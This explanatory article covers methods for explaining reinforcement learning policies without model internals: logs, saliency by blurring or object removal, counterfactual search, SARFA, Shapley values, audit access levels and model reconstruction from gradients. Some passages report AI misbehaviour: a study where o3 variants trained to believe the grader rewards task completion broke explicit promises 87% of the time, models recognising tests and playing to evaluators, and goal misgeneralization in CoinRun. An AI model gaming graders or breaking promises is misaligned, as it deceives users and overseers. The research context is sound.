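# Explaining reinforcement learning policies from derived signals rather than model internals

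## Policies, derived signals and the claims an explanation can make

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Most policies today are neural networks, and inspecting a network's weights rarely reveals why, for example, a simulated car braked. Many explanations therefore use evidence from outside the network, such as logs of what the policy does, changes in its output when its inputs are edited, or a simpler model fitted to its behaviour. The central question of the subject is how much such an explanation can establish about what the policy relies on.

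The usual formal framework is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, and the observation is the part of it that the agent receives. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is part of the state, but she does not appear in the camera image the agent receives.

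A policy π can assign one action to each state, or it can give a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s. Training aims at a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step contributes 8.1 to the return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. Q-values are useful in explanations because they show how much a choice mattered. For example, if braking had a Q-value of 5.0 and coasting 4.9, the choice would make little difference to the expected return, so the policy's preference for braking would hardly need explaining.

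### Signals from outside the network

Model internals are the network's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (the rates at which its output changes with small changes to inputs or weights). *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested the most literal form of explanation from internals. The experimenters printed all 13,586 weights of a small Atari policy as text, gave them to a language model and asked which game the policy had learned to play. The language model could not run code, and it was allowed to answer "untrained".

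A derived signal is anything computed from the policy's inputs, outputs or behaviour that its owner can share without the weights. Another word for it is metadata. Logs of states and actions are the plainest kind, and logged action probabilities add some detail. Someone with query access, the ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs, can obtain more:

- a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how strongly the output responds to it;
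- a saliency profile, which adds those scores up by object or input channel and averages them over many states;
- a counterfactual, an altered state in which the policy would have acted differently;
- a surrogate, a simple readable model fitted to imitate the policy, along with its fidelity, which is how often it acts as the policy does on a stated set of states.

The explanation record consists of the signals that reach whoever reads or writes the explanation. The border between this record and model internals is not perfectly sharp. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, class saliency from gradients as specific to one type of model and saliency from edited inputs as usable on any model. Computing a gradient map requires access to the weights, even though anyone can look at the map later.

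All of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training for a policy that nobody designed to be readable. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes the post-hoc approach as relating a trained policy's observations and actions in an interpretable way. The alternative is to train a readable policy from the start, such as a small decision tree.

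Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why the car braked at this junction, and a global explanation concerns the whole policy. Saliency maps are local, and surrogates are usually global. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way to classify them, adds an intermediate category for explanations of a single sequence of interactions. A saliency map of one frame is evidence about that frame, and extending it to the policy takes many more carefully chosen frames.

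The earliest work on explaining policies assumed an exact model of the environment and inputs that people could already name. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, moved to execution traces, which record what a controller did in which state. Their algorithms described a robot's policy and answered questions from human co-workers, for controllers ranging from hand-written conditional logic to deep reinforcement learning. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017, conference version 2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that this approach depends on hand-crafted state features that are meaningful to people, which an agent that learns from raw pixels does not have. In 2016, two groups, one led by Ziyu Wang and one by Tom Zahavy, had applied gradient saliency, a method from image classification, to game-playing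 agents. Greydanus and colleagues replaced the gradients with small local blurs of the screen. More recently, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical rules from the logged state-action pairs of a neural policy, but people still have to supply the vocabulary for those rules, so the objection about hand-crafted features still applies.

### Four claims

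One practitioner whom Wu and colleagues interviewed described a self-driving car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road. The human driver needs to know whether the car has worked out that a collision is impossible or is simply ignoring the pedestrian. Appropriate trust, which means relying on an agent where it is reliable and not where it is unreliable, turns on the answer. An explanation can address that question at four levels:

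1. Response: the output changes when this part of the input changes.
2. Reliance: the policy acts differently when this feature of the environment changes and the rest stays fixed.
3. Representation: the network encodes this concept internally.
4. Aim: the policy acts so as to bring about this outcome, including in situations unlike those of its training.

A policy's response to a pedestrian is easy to show by blurring the pedestrian, running the policy again and comparing the outputs. Showing that the policy relies on the pedestrian takes an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether behaviour changes, and the change has to be one the environment could produce. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that a blurred or masked screen is usually an image the game would never produce, so the policy's output may reflect the oddity of the image as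 much as the absence of the object. They instead edit the state of the game and render the screen from the edited state.

Claims about what a policy represents are harder still to support, because behaviour that seems to come from an inner concept can have other sources. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level with one wrong push. A type of network called DRC plays it well without an explicit model of the game, and plays better when given extra computation before its first move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did not treat this planning-like behaviour as proof of planning, because other mechanisms might produce it in these environments. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's activations at one square of the board and predict which way a box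 will next leave that square. The probes did far better than equivalent classifiers given only the raw board. The researchers then altered the activations to steer the agent into a different plan, which, like the probing, requires access to the network's internals.

A network can encode information that has little effect on what it does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) measured both how well probes predict and how often editing the activations along a probe's direction changes the agent's action to match. For the direction in which boxes will move, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 86.4 out of 100, and the edits worked in 49.3% of cases on average. For the direction in which the agent itself will move, the score was 72.3, and the edits worked in 7.1% of cases.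 The four claims require increasingly strong evidence, and showing that a network represents information does not show that it relies on it.

An agent's behaviour can sometimes support a claim about what it represents, without any inspection of its internals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which competently pursues a large set of simple goals must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy, and the proof yields algorithms for extracting that model. The theorem requires a fully observed environment and an agent that takes its goal as an input and stays within a bounded distance of the best possible performance across many goals, so it does not cover a policy trained for one game under one reward.

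Several aims usually fit an agent's behaviour, though aims are what people are most tempted to infer from it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Its success in training had fitted both "get the coin" and "go right". The new behaviour also fitted "go to the tall wall", so the researchers needed further experiments to favour "go right".

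The same problem now arises in large language models trained with reinforcement learning. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its automated grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created conditions in which the two would behave differently. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They further trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other on documents saying that it rewards honesty. For a late version, the first copy broke an explicit promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment measures only behaviour, but the intervention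 changes the model's weights, which an outsider with query access cannot do. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt instead would not be safe, because a capable model may recognise a test and act on what it thinks the evaluator wants.

In practice, people move from one kind of claim to the next without new evidence. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the salient region as the agent's focus. Forty (87%) also proposed what the policy had learned, and only three came with any additional experiment. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, found that blurring a Pong agent's own paddle changed its output, while blurring the ball hardly did. This finding is about what the agent's output responds to. They concluded from it that the agent "attends to very little besides its own paddle",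 and then that it appeared to have overfitted to its opponent by memorising a winning sequence of moves. That may well be right, but it is also a claim about how the agent will play against a different opponent, which could be tested by changing the opponent.

Some of the surveyed claims cannot be tested. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Other claims are easy to check. Annasamy and Sycara suspected in 2019 that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. Such checks help assess faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what drives the policy's actions, rather than how plausible it sounds.

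### The obstacle and the warning lamp

A policy's logs may not be enough to determine which inputs it relies on. In an invented example, a driving policy receives two yes/no inputs at each step: whether there is an obstacle ahead and whether a dashboard warning lamp is lit. The two inputs have the same value in every logged step. Three candidate policies could have produced the log. The first brakes with probability 0.9 when there is an obstacle, the second when the lamp is lit, and the third when either is true. Otherwise, each brakes with probability 0.1.

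| Obstacle | Lamp | In the logs? | Obstacle policy | Lamp policy | Either policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | never | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| no | yes | never | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose the log holds n steps with both inputs on, k of them with braking, and m steps with both off, j of them with braking. The probability of those actions is

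0.9ᵏ · 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ · 0.1ʲ · 0.9ᵐ⁻ʲ

and it is the same under all three policies. In a log of 1,000 steps with 300 obstacles, each policy would brake about 340 times. A reader who starts out giving the lamp policy one chance in three must still give it one chance in three after a million steps. Logging the action probabilities does not help, since those also match at every step. The policies come apart only in a conflict state, one in which two features that normally agree are set to disagree, and the log contains none.

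Real training data can have the same defect. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human, from images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings very well by braking when the light is on, but it then fails on the road, where it has to brake before the light comes on. This light is an effect of braking, whereas the lamp in the invented example goes with the obstacle. A network that fits the recordings better can even drive worse. The paper cites a comparison of two such networks in a simulated city, one of which also received the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out human driving better, but when it controlled the car it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

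## Choosing the access and the signals to record

In the invented driving example, a few queries with an obstacle ahead and the lamp unlit could distinguish the obstacle policy from the lamp policy, whereas a million logged steps could not. An outsider can submit those queries only if the policy's owner allows it. The access that the owner grants therefore limits the methods an outsider can use and the claims (response, reliance, representation or aim) that those methods can support.

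| Access | Methods it permits | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Summaries of behaviour, surrogates fitted to logged steps | Response, in the rare case that two logged inputs differ in a single feature |
| Queries that return an action | Counterfactual search, tests of a surrogate on chosen inputs | Response; reliance, if the environment could produce the edited input |
| Queries that return probabilities or values | Saliency from edited inputs, measures of how close a decision was | Response and reliance, on the same condition, with the size of each effect |
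| Editing of the environment state | Interventions, conflict states, whole episodes in altered environments | Reliance; some evidence about aims |
| Summaries the owner computes from gradients | Reading saliency maps and profiles that take internals to produce | Response, if the owner's account is accurate |

None of these arrangements gives outsiders access to the network's activations, so they cannot support claims about what the network represents, except in special cases such as the highly competent, goal-conditioned agents in *General agents contain world models*.

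### From logs to edited environments

Logs are good evidence of what happened. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of diagnosing agents built on large language models. Attribution scores, which rate how much each feature contributes to an outcome, identified broad aspects of behaviour that went with success across many runs, but did not locate the constraint an agent had broken in a particular failed run. A language model that read the execution log without seeing the outcome did locate it, and found inconsistent state tracking 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Diagnosis from logs shows where a run went wrong, but not which inputs the agent was responding to.

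You can tell from a log that a feature affects the policy's action probabilities only if the log happens to contain two inputs that differ in that feature alone and have different recorded probabilities. Such pairs occur in environments with a few discrete features, but two camera frames almost never differ in only one object.

People often fit surrogates to logs, and the data a surrogate needs is more useful to know than how surveys classify it. The surveys disagree on that, since Gajcin and Dusparic list global surrogates as specific to one type of model, while Saulières counts explanations drawn from surrogates as applicable to any. A decision tree by Coppens and colleagues, which Gajcin and Dusparic describe, needed only pairs of states and actions, which most logs contain. A tree by Liu and colleagues imitated the policy's Q-values, so it also needed those values for every step. Gaps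 in the data limit both kinds of tree, so one fitted to the invented driving log might split on either the lamp or the obstacle.

An outsider who can query a policy for its actions can search for the smallest change to a state that alters the decision. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this without weights or gradients, for deterministic policies whose states are made up of separate variables. In one state of a simulated taxi task, a trained policy picked up a passenger. It still did so when the researchers changed the destination to either of two other stops, but its action changed when they moved the taxi one cell or moved the passenger. The search also covers states that could never occur in the task, and results for those states show how the policy responds to a change but not what it relies on.

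Recording only the action can miss changes in the policy's action probabilities. If switching off a lamp lowers the probability of braking from 0.95 to 0.55, braking is still the most likely action, so a query that returns only the most likely action gives the same answer as before. If a policy draws its actions at random, a single answer may be due to chance. In the driving example, each time the policy brakes for an obstacle with the lamp off, the odds in favour of the obstacle policy over the lamp policy increase by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so three such answers in a row multiply them by 729. These answers don't distinguish the obstacle policy from one that brakes for either signal. That requires testing the opposite conflict state, with the lamp lit and the road clear.

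A query that returns probabilities gives the 0.9 or the 0.1 directly. It also allows an outsider to measure saliency from edited inputs.

All of these queries use inputs that the outsider has made up. The outsider can instead edit the environment state, as Atrey and colleagues did with Atari games. This offers the best evidence about aims because the policy can continue from the edited state for a whole episode. Langosco and colleagues, for example, had to run whole levels with the coin moved to see where their agent would go. Editing the state requires a simulator, or a physical set-up that someone can safely rearrange, but not access to the weights.

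### Who computes a signal and who reads it

Layer-wise relevance propagation, like a gradient map, requires access to the network's internals to compute, but the result can be read without them. The method distributes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every input has a share.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) applied relevance propagation to agents, including some that play Atari games. They selected the neurons in the last hidden layer that accounted for 90% of the relevance, traced each one back to the pixels, and added up the relevance for each object. The resulting table has one number per object, such as the ball or the paddle. A reader can't tell from the table which neurons contributed or which saliency method produced the numbers.

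Such a table is at best evidence about response. Beylier and colleagues write that their profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the features, so they also tested behaviour in altered environments, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. A reader with query access can partly check the owner's table by computing a comparable one from edited inputs. A mismatch would not prove the owner's table wrong, because saliency methods can disagree and there is no ground truth to judge them by.

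The division between owner and outsider depends partly on how many queries the outsider needs. An outsider who sees numerical outputs can estimate a gradient by changing each input number slightly in turn and querying again. This takes three queries per decision for a policy that reads two continuous numbers, and 28,225 for an Atari policy that reads four frames of 84 by 84 pixels.

### A specimen record

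Suppose the owner of the invented car has deployed the lamp policy and hands over the following record of one decision. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Error that its absence invites |
|---|---|---|
| Observation identifier | Run 12, step 340, with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the stored input | The reader attaches the explanation to a similar-looking moment |
| Action | Brake, out of brake and coast | The reader assumes the most probable action, though the policy takes the other one step in ten |
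| Probabilities | Brake 0.9, coast 0.1 | A near tie and a firm preference look alike |
| Saliency by object | Lamp 0.8, obstacle 0.0 (the fall in the probability of braking on removing each) | The reader supplies the most plausible cause, the obstacle |
| Nearest counterfactual | Lamp off, obstacle still present: coast 0.9 | The reader takes a high saliency score to mean that the action would change, which it need not |
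| Policy version | Hash of the weights file | The reader applies the explanation to a retrained policy |
| Random seed | 7 | A rerun gives a different action, and the reader blames the record |

Without the saliency and counterfactual entries, almost anyone would write that the car braked for the obstacle. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that attributions for a single step are informative only alongside the actions the agent could have taken and the state variables behind the choice, and they recommend replaying runs under fixed seeds as a check. The saliency entry should say who ran the analysis and which method they used, since a gradient score and a fall in probability are different quantities. If the policy has a memory, the identifier must point to the whole episode up to that step, because the same frame can produce different actions after different histories.

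The version field matters because it shows whether an explanation still applies to the deployed model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion about a leading AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model and the software around it change. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions fail. For an explanation record, the obvious condition is that the deployed weights still match the recorded hash.

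*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparable record for agents built on language models, called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It includes a summary of the agent's plan with the alternatives it rejected, a log of its tool calls, hashes of the evidence, signatures and timestamps. If a signature or hash fails, software holds the decision for human review. Raza and colleagues would derive different views from the same record, such as a plain-language summary for users and a signed, replayable version for auditors. They have not tried the packet in a deployed system. It has no field for saliency or a tested counterfactual, so it could show that a log is authentic without showing what the agent relied on.

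### What explanations disclose

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) note that companies may keep a model secret because it has competitive value, because people could game a model they can inspect, or because it could leak information about its training data. They show that gradient explanations can reveal such a model. The gradient of a linear model, f(x) = w·x, is w itself, so a single gradient map reveals the whole model. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, they proved that, under a condition on the weights, on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough to recover an equivalent network. Recovering it from ordinary outputs would take at least on the order of dh queries, which is far more for images.

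Their experiments used image classifiers. Ten gradient answers were enough to build a copy of a small convolutional network that read handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, while the same task took 1,000 ordinary outputs. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of only about ten. Averaging the gradients over nearby inputs, a common way to make saliency maps cleaner, gave almost no protection against copying.

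These results concern full gradient maps. A table of saliency by object contains far fewer numbers, perhaps three instead of the 784 in one gradient map of a digit, and presumably discloses much less, though Milli and colleagues did not test such tables. But if a policy has only a few named inputs, a table of gradients by input is the full gradient, and if the policy is also linear, those gradients are its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator could also infer details of a model's architecture from the log-probabilities it returns.

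### Proving where an explanation came from

The reader of a record has the opposite worry, that an owner with an interest in the result might supply a misleading record. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) deals with one part of this problem, how to check that an explanation came from the same model as the decision. The paper's example is a bank that refuses a loan and wants to keep its model secret.

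The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The applicant then receives the prediction, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is cryptographic evidence that the committed model and the agreed explanation method produced the result, and reveals nothing further about the weights. The explanation method is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs at random points near the applicant's data. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, so the bank cannot choose the points.

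Yadav and colleagues tested this on small classifiers of tabular data. For networks with two layers of 16 units, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about 90 seconds, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. Most policy networks are much larger, and a car's policy acts many times a second. At these speeds, it would be practical to produce proofs for a few disputed decisions, but not for every step.

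A valid proof shows where an explanation came from, but not whether it is faithful. Yadav and colleagues also say that it cannot rule out a model trained to give innocuous explanations alongside biased predictions. For records of past decisions, the proof also does not show that the recorded input is the one the system received. A loan applicant supplies the input, but the observation in a driving record comes from the owner, and the car may never have received it.

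### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than query access. They distinguish black-box access, which lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs, from grey-box access to limited internal information and white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. They use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

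They argue that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. They add that explanations built from queries often misidentify causes, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Gradients, by contrast, help find inputs on which a system fails, including ones that defeat reinforcement learning agents.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it works for any kind of model, lets auditors keep asking new questions, and gives answers that are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The main opposition to deeper access comes from owners. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues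 quote and call unsubstantiated. Owners have better reasons to object, since leaked weights could help competitors or people who want to misuse the model, and supervising auditors takes up staff time. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to have deep access, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

In this dispute, access to the weights matters less for a reinforcement learning policy than for a language model, at least when the question is what the policy relies on. An auditor who can edit the simulator can test causes directly, which answers the objection that query-based explanations get causes wrong. The objection about guarantees still stands. If a driving policy fails only in front of one unusual road sign, an auditor who never thinks to place that sign in the simulator will miss the failure, whereas gradients might have pointed towards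 it.

As a compromise, auditors could use the interfaces Casper and colleagues describe to run their own analyses on a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor would then choose the states and the computation, so the owner would no longer decide what goes into the summary. The interface has to restrict what it returns, because the gradient results show that someone can copy a model without access to its weights.

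Practice falls well short of this for the most capable language models. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators usually get black-box access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box for a significant jump in capability, and white-box for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

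## Computing saliency by changing the input

An analyst who can see a policy's probabilities or values, but not its internals, can make a saliency map by removing part of the input, running the policy again and recording how much the output changes. The map depends heavily on what replaces the removed part, which output the analyst scores, and how much they remove at once.

### Blurring one patch at a time

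The Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied receive one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels at each step. A single network, with a memory of earlier frames, produces an estimate of the value V and one raw score, or logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b. The saliency map for one frame takes six steps:

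1. Run the policy on the original frame and store the logits and the value.
2. Make a blurred copy of the whole frame, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
3. Pick a location (i, j) and blend the blurred copy into the original around it. The blending weight is 1 at the centre and falls off as a Gaussian with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
4. Run the policy on the blended frame, leaving the earlier frames as they were.
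5. Score the location by half the squared change in the logits.
6. Repeat at every fifth pixel across and down, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

If I is the frame, A its blurred copy, M the blending weights and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, the edited frame and the score are

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S(i, j) = ½ Σ (z(a) − z′(a))²

where z′ are the logits for the edited frame and the sum runs over all actions. A separate map for the value estimate uses ½(V − V′)² at each location.

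A step of 5 pixels on an 80-by-80 frame gives 16 × 16 = 256 locations, so one frame needs 257 runs of the network, including the run on the original. The same runs supply both maps. Greydanus and colleagues examined three episodes of 2,000 frames for each of their strong agents, which comes to about 1.5 million runs per agent. An outsider who cannot save and restore the network's memory needs far more runs, because every query about frame 1,000 means replaying the 999 frames before it.

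Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because the older practice of covering part of a picture with a grey square adds edges and colour. A grey square might, for instance, raise an image classifier's confidence that the picture contains an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong gives the policy less precise information about the ball's position without adding a hard edge. However, blurring an evenly coloured area hardly changes it, so the middle of a large plain object scores close to zero even if the policy relies on it.

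The policy map and the value map can highlight the same object at different times. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien while the agent was taking aim, and the value map highlighted it shortly before the hit. In Pong, after the agent played a shot its opponent could not reach, saliency centred entirely on the ball, although neither paddle could affect the point any more. A bright region therefore marks an input that affects the output, even when the choice of action no longer matters. Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to identify agents that had learned to use planted hints.

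### Which output to score

The sum over all actions can be above zero even when the policy's behaviour doesn't change. If a blur adds 1 to each of six logits, the probabilities stay the same, but the score is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3. Computing the score from probabilities would avoid this, but Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps. Someone who has only the probabilities cannot reproduce a logit-based map exactly, because probabilities determine the logits only up to a shared constant.

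Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored only the action the agent chose, and they removed whole objects. Their program finds each object by sliding a small template image across the screen, paints the object over in the background colour and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the screen without the object. The sign carries information that a squared change discards: w is positive for an object that raises the expected return and negative for one that lowers it. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at two runs per object, and storing the result for the original screen would cut this to one run per object plus one. A reader gets a score for each ghost or pellet and does not have to interpret a smear of bright pixels, but only for objects that somebody has made a template for.

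A Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) analyses a chess position in which this makes both methods give misleading results. The engine Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but both methods mark it as salient because removing it lowers the value of every move. The blur method's formula also marks a black pawn on c6, because removing the pawn improves a different bishop move.

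Puri and colleagues proposed a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It first applies a softmax to the Q-values of all moves and takes Δp, the fall in the chosen move's share when a feature is removed. It then applies a softmax to the other moves alone and measures how far their shares shift relative to one another, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The final score combines the two:

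K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

An invented position shows the differences. There are three legal moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and the policy plays the first.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Half the squared change, all moves | Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Knight | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |

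SARFA removes the queen from the explanation, as intended. It has much less effect on the pawn, because K hardly affects the score when Δp is small. Increasing K from 0.90 to 1 would raise the pawn's score only from 0.263 to 0.267. It is also debatable whether the pawn should score zero. Puri and colleagues count it as irrelevant because it does not affect the value of the move played. But the pawn keeps the second move from being just as good, so anyone asking why the policy did not play that move needs to know about it.

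Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty club-level players solving chess puzzles. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps from the blur method, and 25% with maps from Iyer and colleagues' method. So a map that highlights the wrong pieces can be worse than none. The test measured how much the maps helped people solve puzzles, and a map could help them while misrepresenting how the engine chose its move.

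### Inputs that can stand in for each other

All of these methods remove one thing at a time, which fails when either of two inputs would be enough to produce the action. Suppose the invented car has the policy that brakes for either the obstacle or the lamp, and both are present. It brakes with probability 0.9. Removing either input alone leaves that probability unchanged, so both score 0. Only removing both lowers it to 0.1.

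The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players, deals with this by averaging each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties make a majority, so when all three vote together, no single party's departure changes the result, but each party's Shapley value is a third.

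For a policy, the players are the n features of a state, and v(C) is the probability of the action when only the features in the set C are available. The value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i. With two features there are only two orders, and each has a weight of one half. If "removed" means "set to no", the obstacle's score under the policy that brakes for either is

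½ (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4

When the obstacle is added first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. When the lamp is added first, it has already raised the probability to 0.9 before the obstacle is added. The obstacle and the lamp each get a score of 0.4, and the two scores add up to the total difference of 0.8.

This adding-up is one of four conditions that together single out the Shapley value. The others are that features with equal contributions get equal scores, that a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and that the scores for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of their scores. Beechey and colleagues treat these conditions as a definition of fair credit, but the conditions do not guarantee that the scores reveal how the policy works. A policy that brakes only when both inputs are on would also give 0.4 to each, although it does the opposite of the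 "either" policy in both conflict states. The underlying probabilities of the two policies differ in those states. They are 0.9 for the "either" policy with both inputs or just one, and 0.1 with neither, while for the second policy they are 0.9 with both inputs and 0.1 otherwise. When there are only a few features, the explanation record should include these probabilities beside the scores.

This is impossible with many features, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, which has 16 features and so 65,536 subsets, and describe this size as close to the limit of what is feasible.

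The same arithmetic can explain quantities other than the choice of action. Their first paper on the subject, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), applied it to the agent's performance, and the 2025 framework distinguishes three targets:

- Behaviour is the probability of the action.
- The outcome is the expected return if the agent had to act in this state without the missing features and behaved normally everywhere else.
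- A prediction is somebody's estimate of the return, which may come from the agent's own value function or from an observer.

The three kinds of score can disagree completely. In one example, a vehicle follows the arrow on a road sign at a junction where both routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign affects behaviour but not the outcome. In another, a noughts-and-crosses agent has to block a line against a perfect opponent. The opponent's two marks get the highest scores for the outcome, because an agent that could not read them might fail to block and lose. Every square scores zero for the prediction, because every game under this policy ends in a draw and no square helps to forecast the result. A value map like the one from the blur method explains predictions, so it is a mistake to read it as an account of why the agent acted. Outcome scores also require more access than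 the other two, because finding the return requires playing on from the state.

### What replaces the removed part

Setting an input to "no" is a natural way to remove a warning lamp, but many inputs have no value that means "missing". A speed of zero, for example, describes a stationary car. *ReShap* (2026) notes that a trained policy is undefined for partial inputs and warns that naive masking can create states unlike any in training and so produce unreliable scores.

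Beechey and colleagues mainly use a replacement that avoids impossible states. They average the policy's output over the states it actually visits that match the features still available:

v(C) = E[ π(a | S) | S matches s on the features in C ]

Apply this to the invented car with the policy that reads only the lamp, and suppose that half the logged steps have both inputs on and half have both off. With no features available, the average probability of braking is 0.5. With only the obstacle available, every matching step in the log also has the lamp lit, so the average is 0.9. With the lamp, or with both, it is 0.9 again. The obstacle's score is

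½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.2

although the policy never reads the obstacle. The table gives the scores for all three candidate policies when both inputs are on, with the obstacle's score first.

| Replacement for a removed input | Obstacle policy | Lamp policy | Either policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| A logged value, drawn regardless of the other input | 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 |
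| A logged value that occurs with the other input | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |

With the replacement in the bottom row, the method evaluates the three policies only in logged states, so they are as hard to tell apart as they were in the log.

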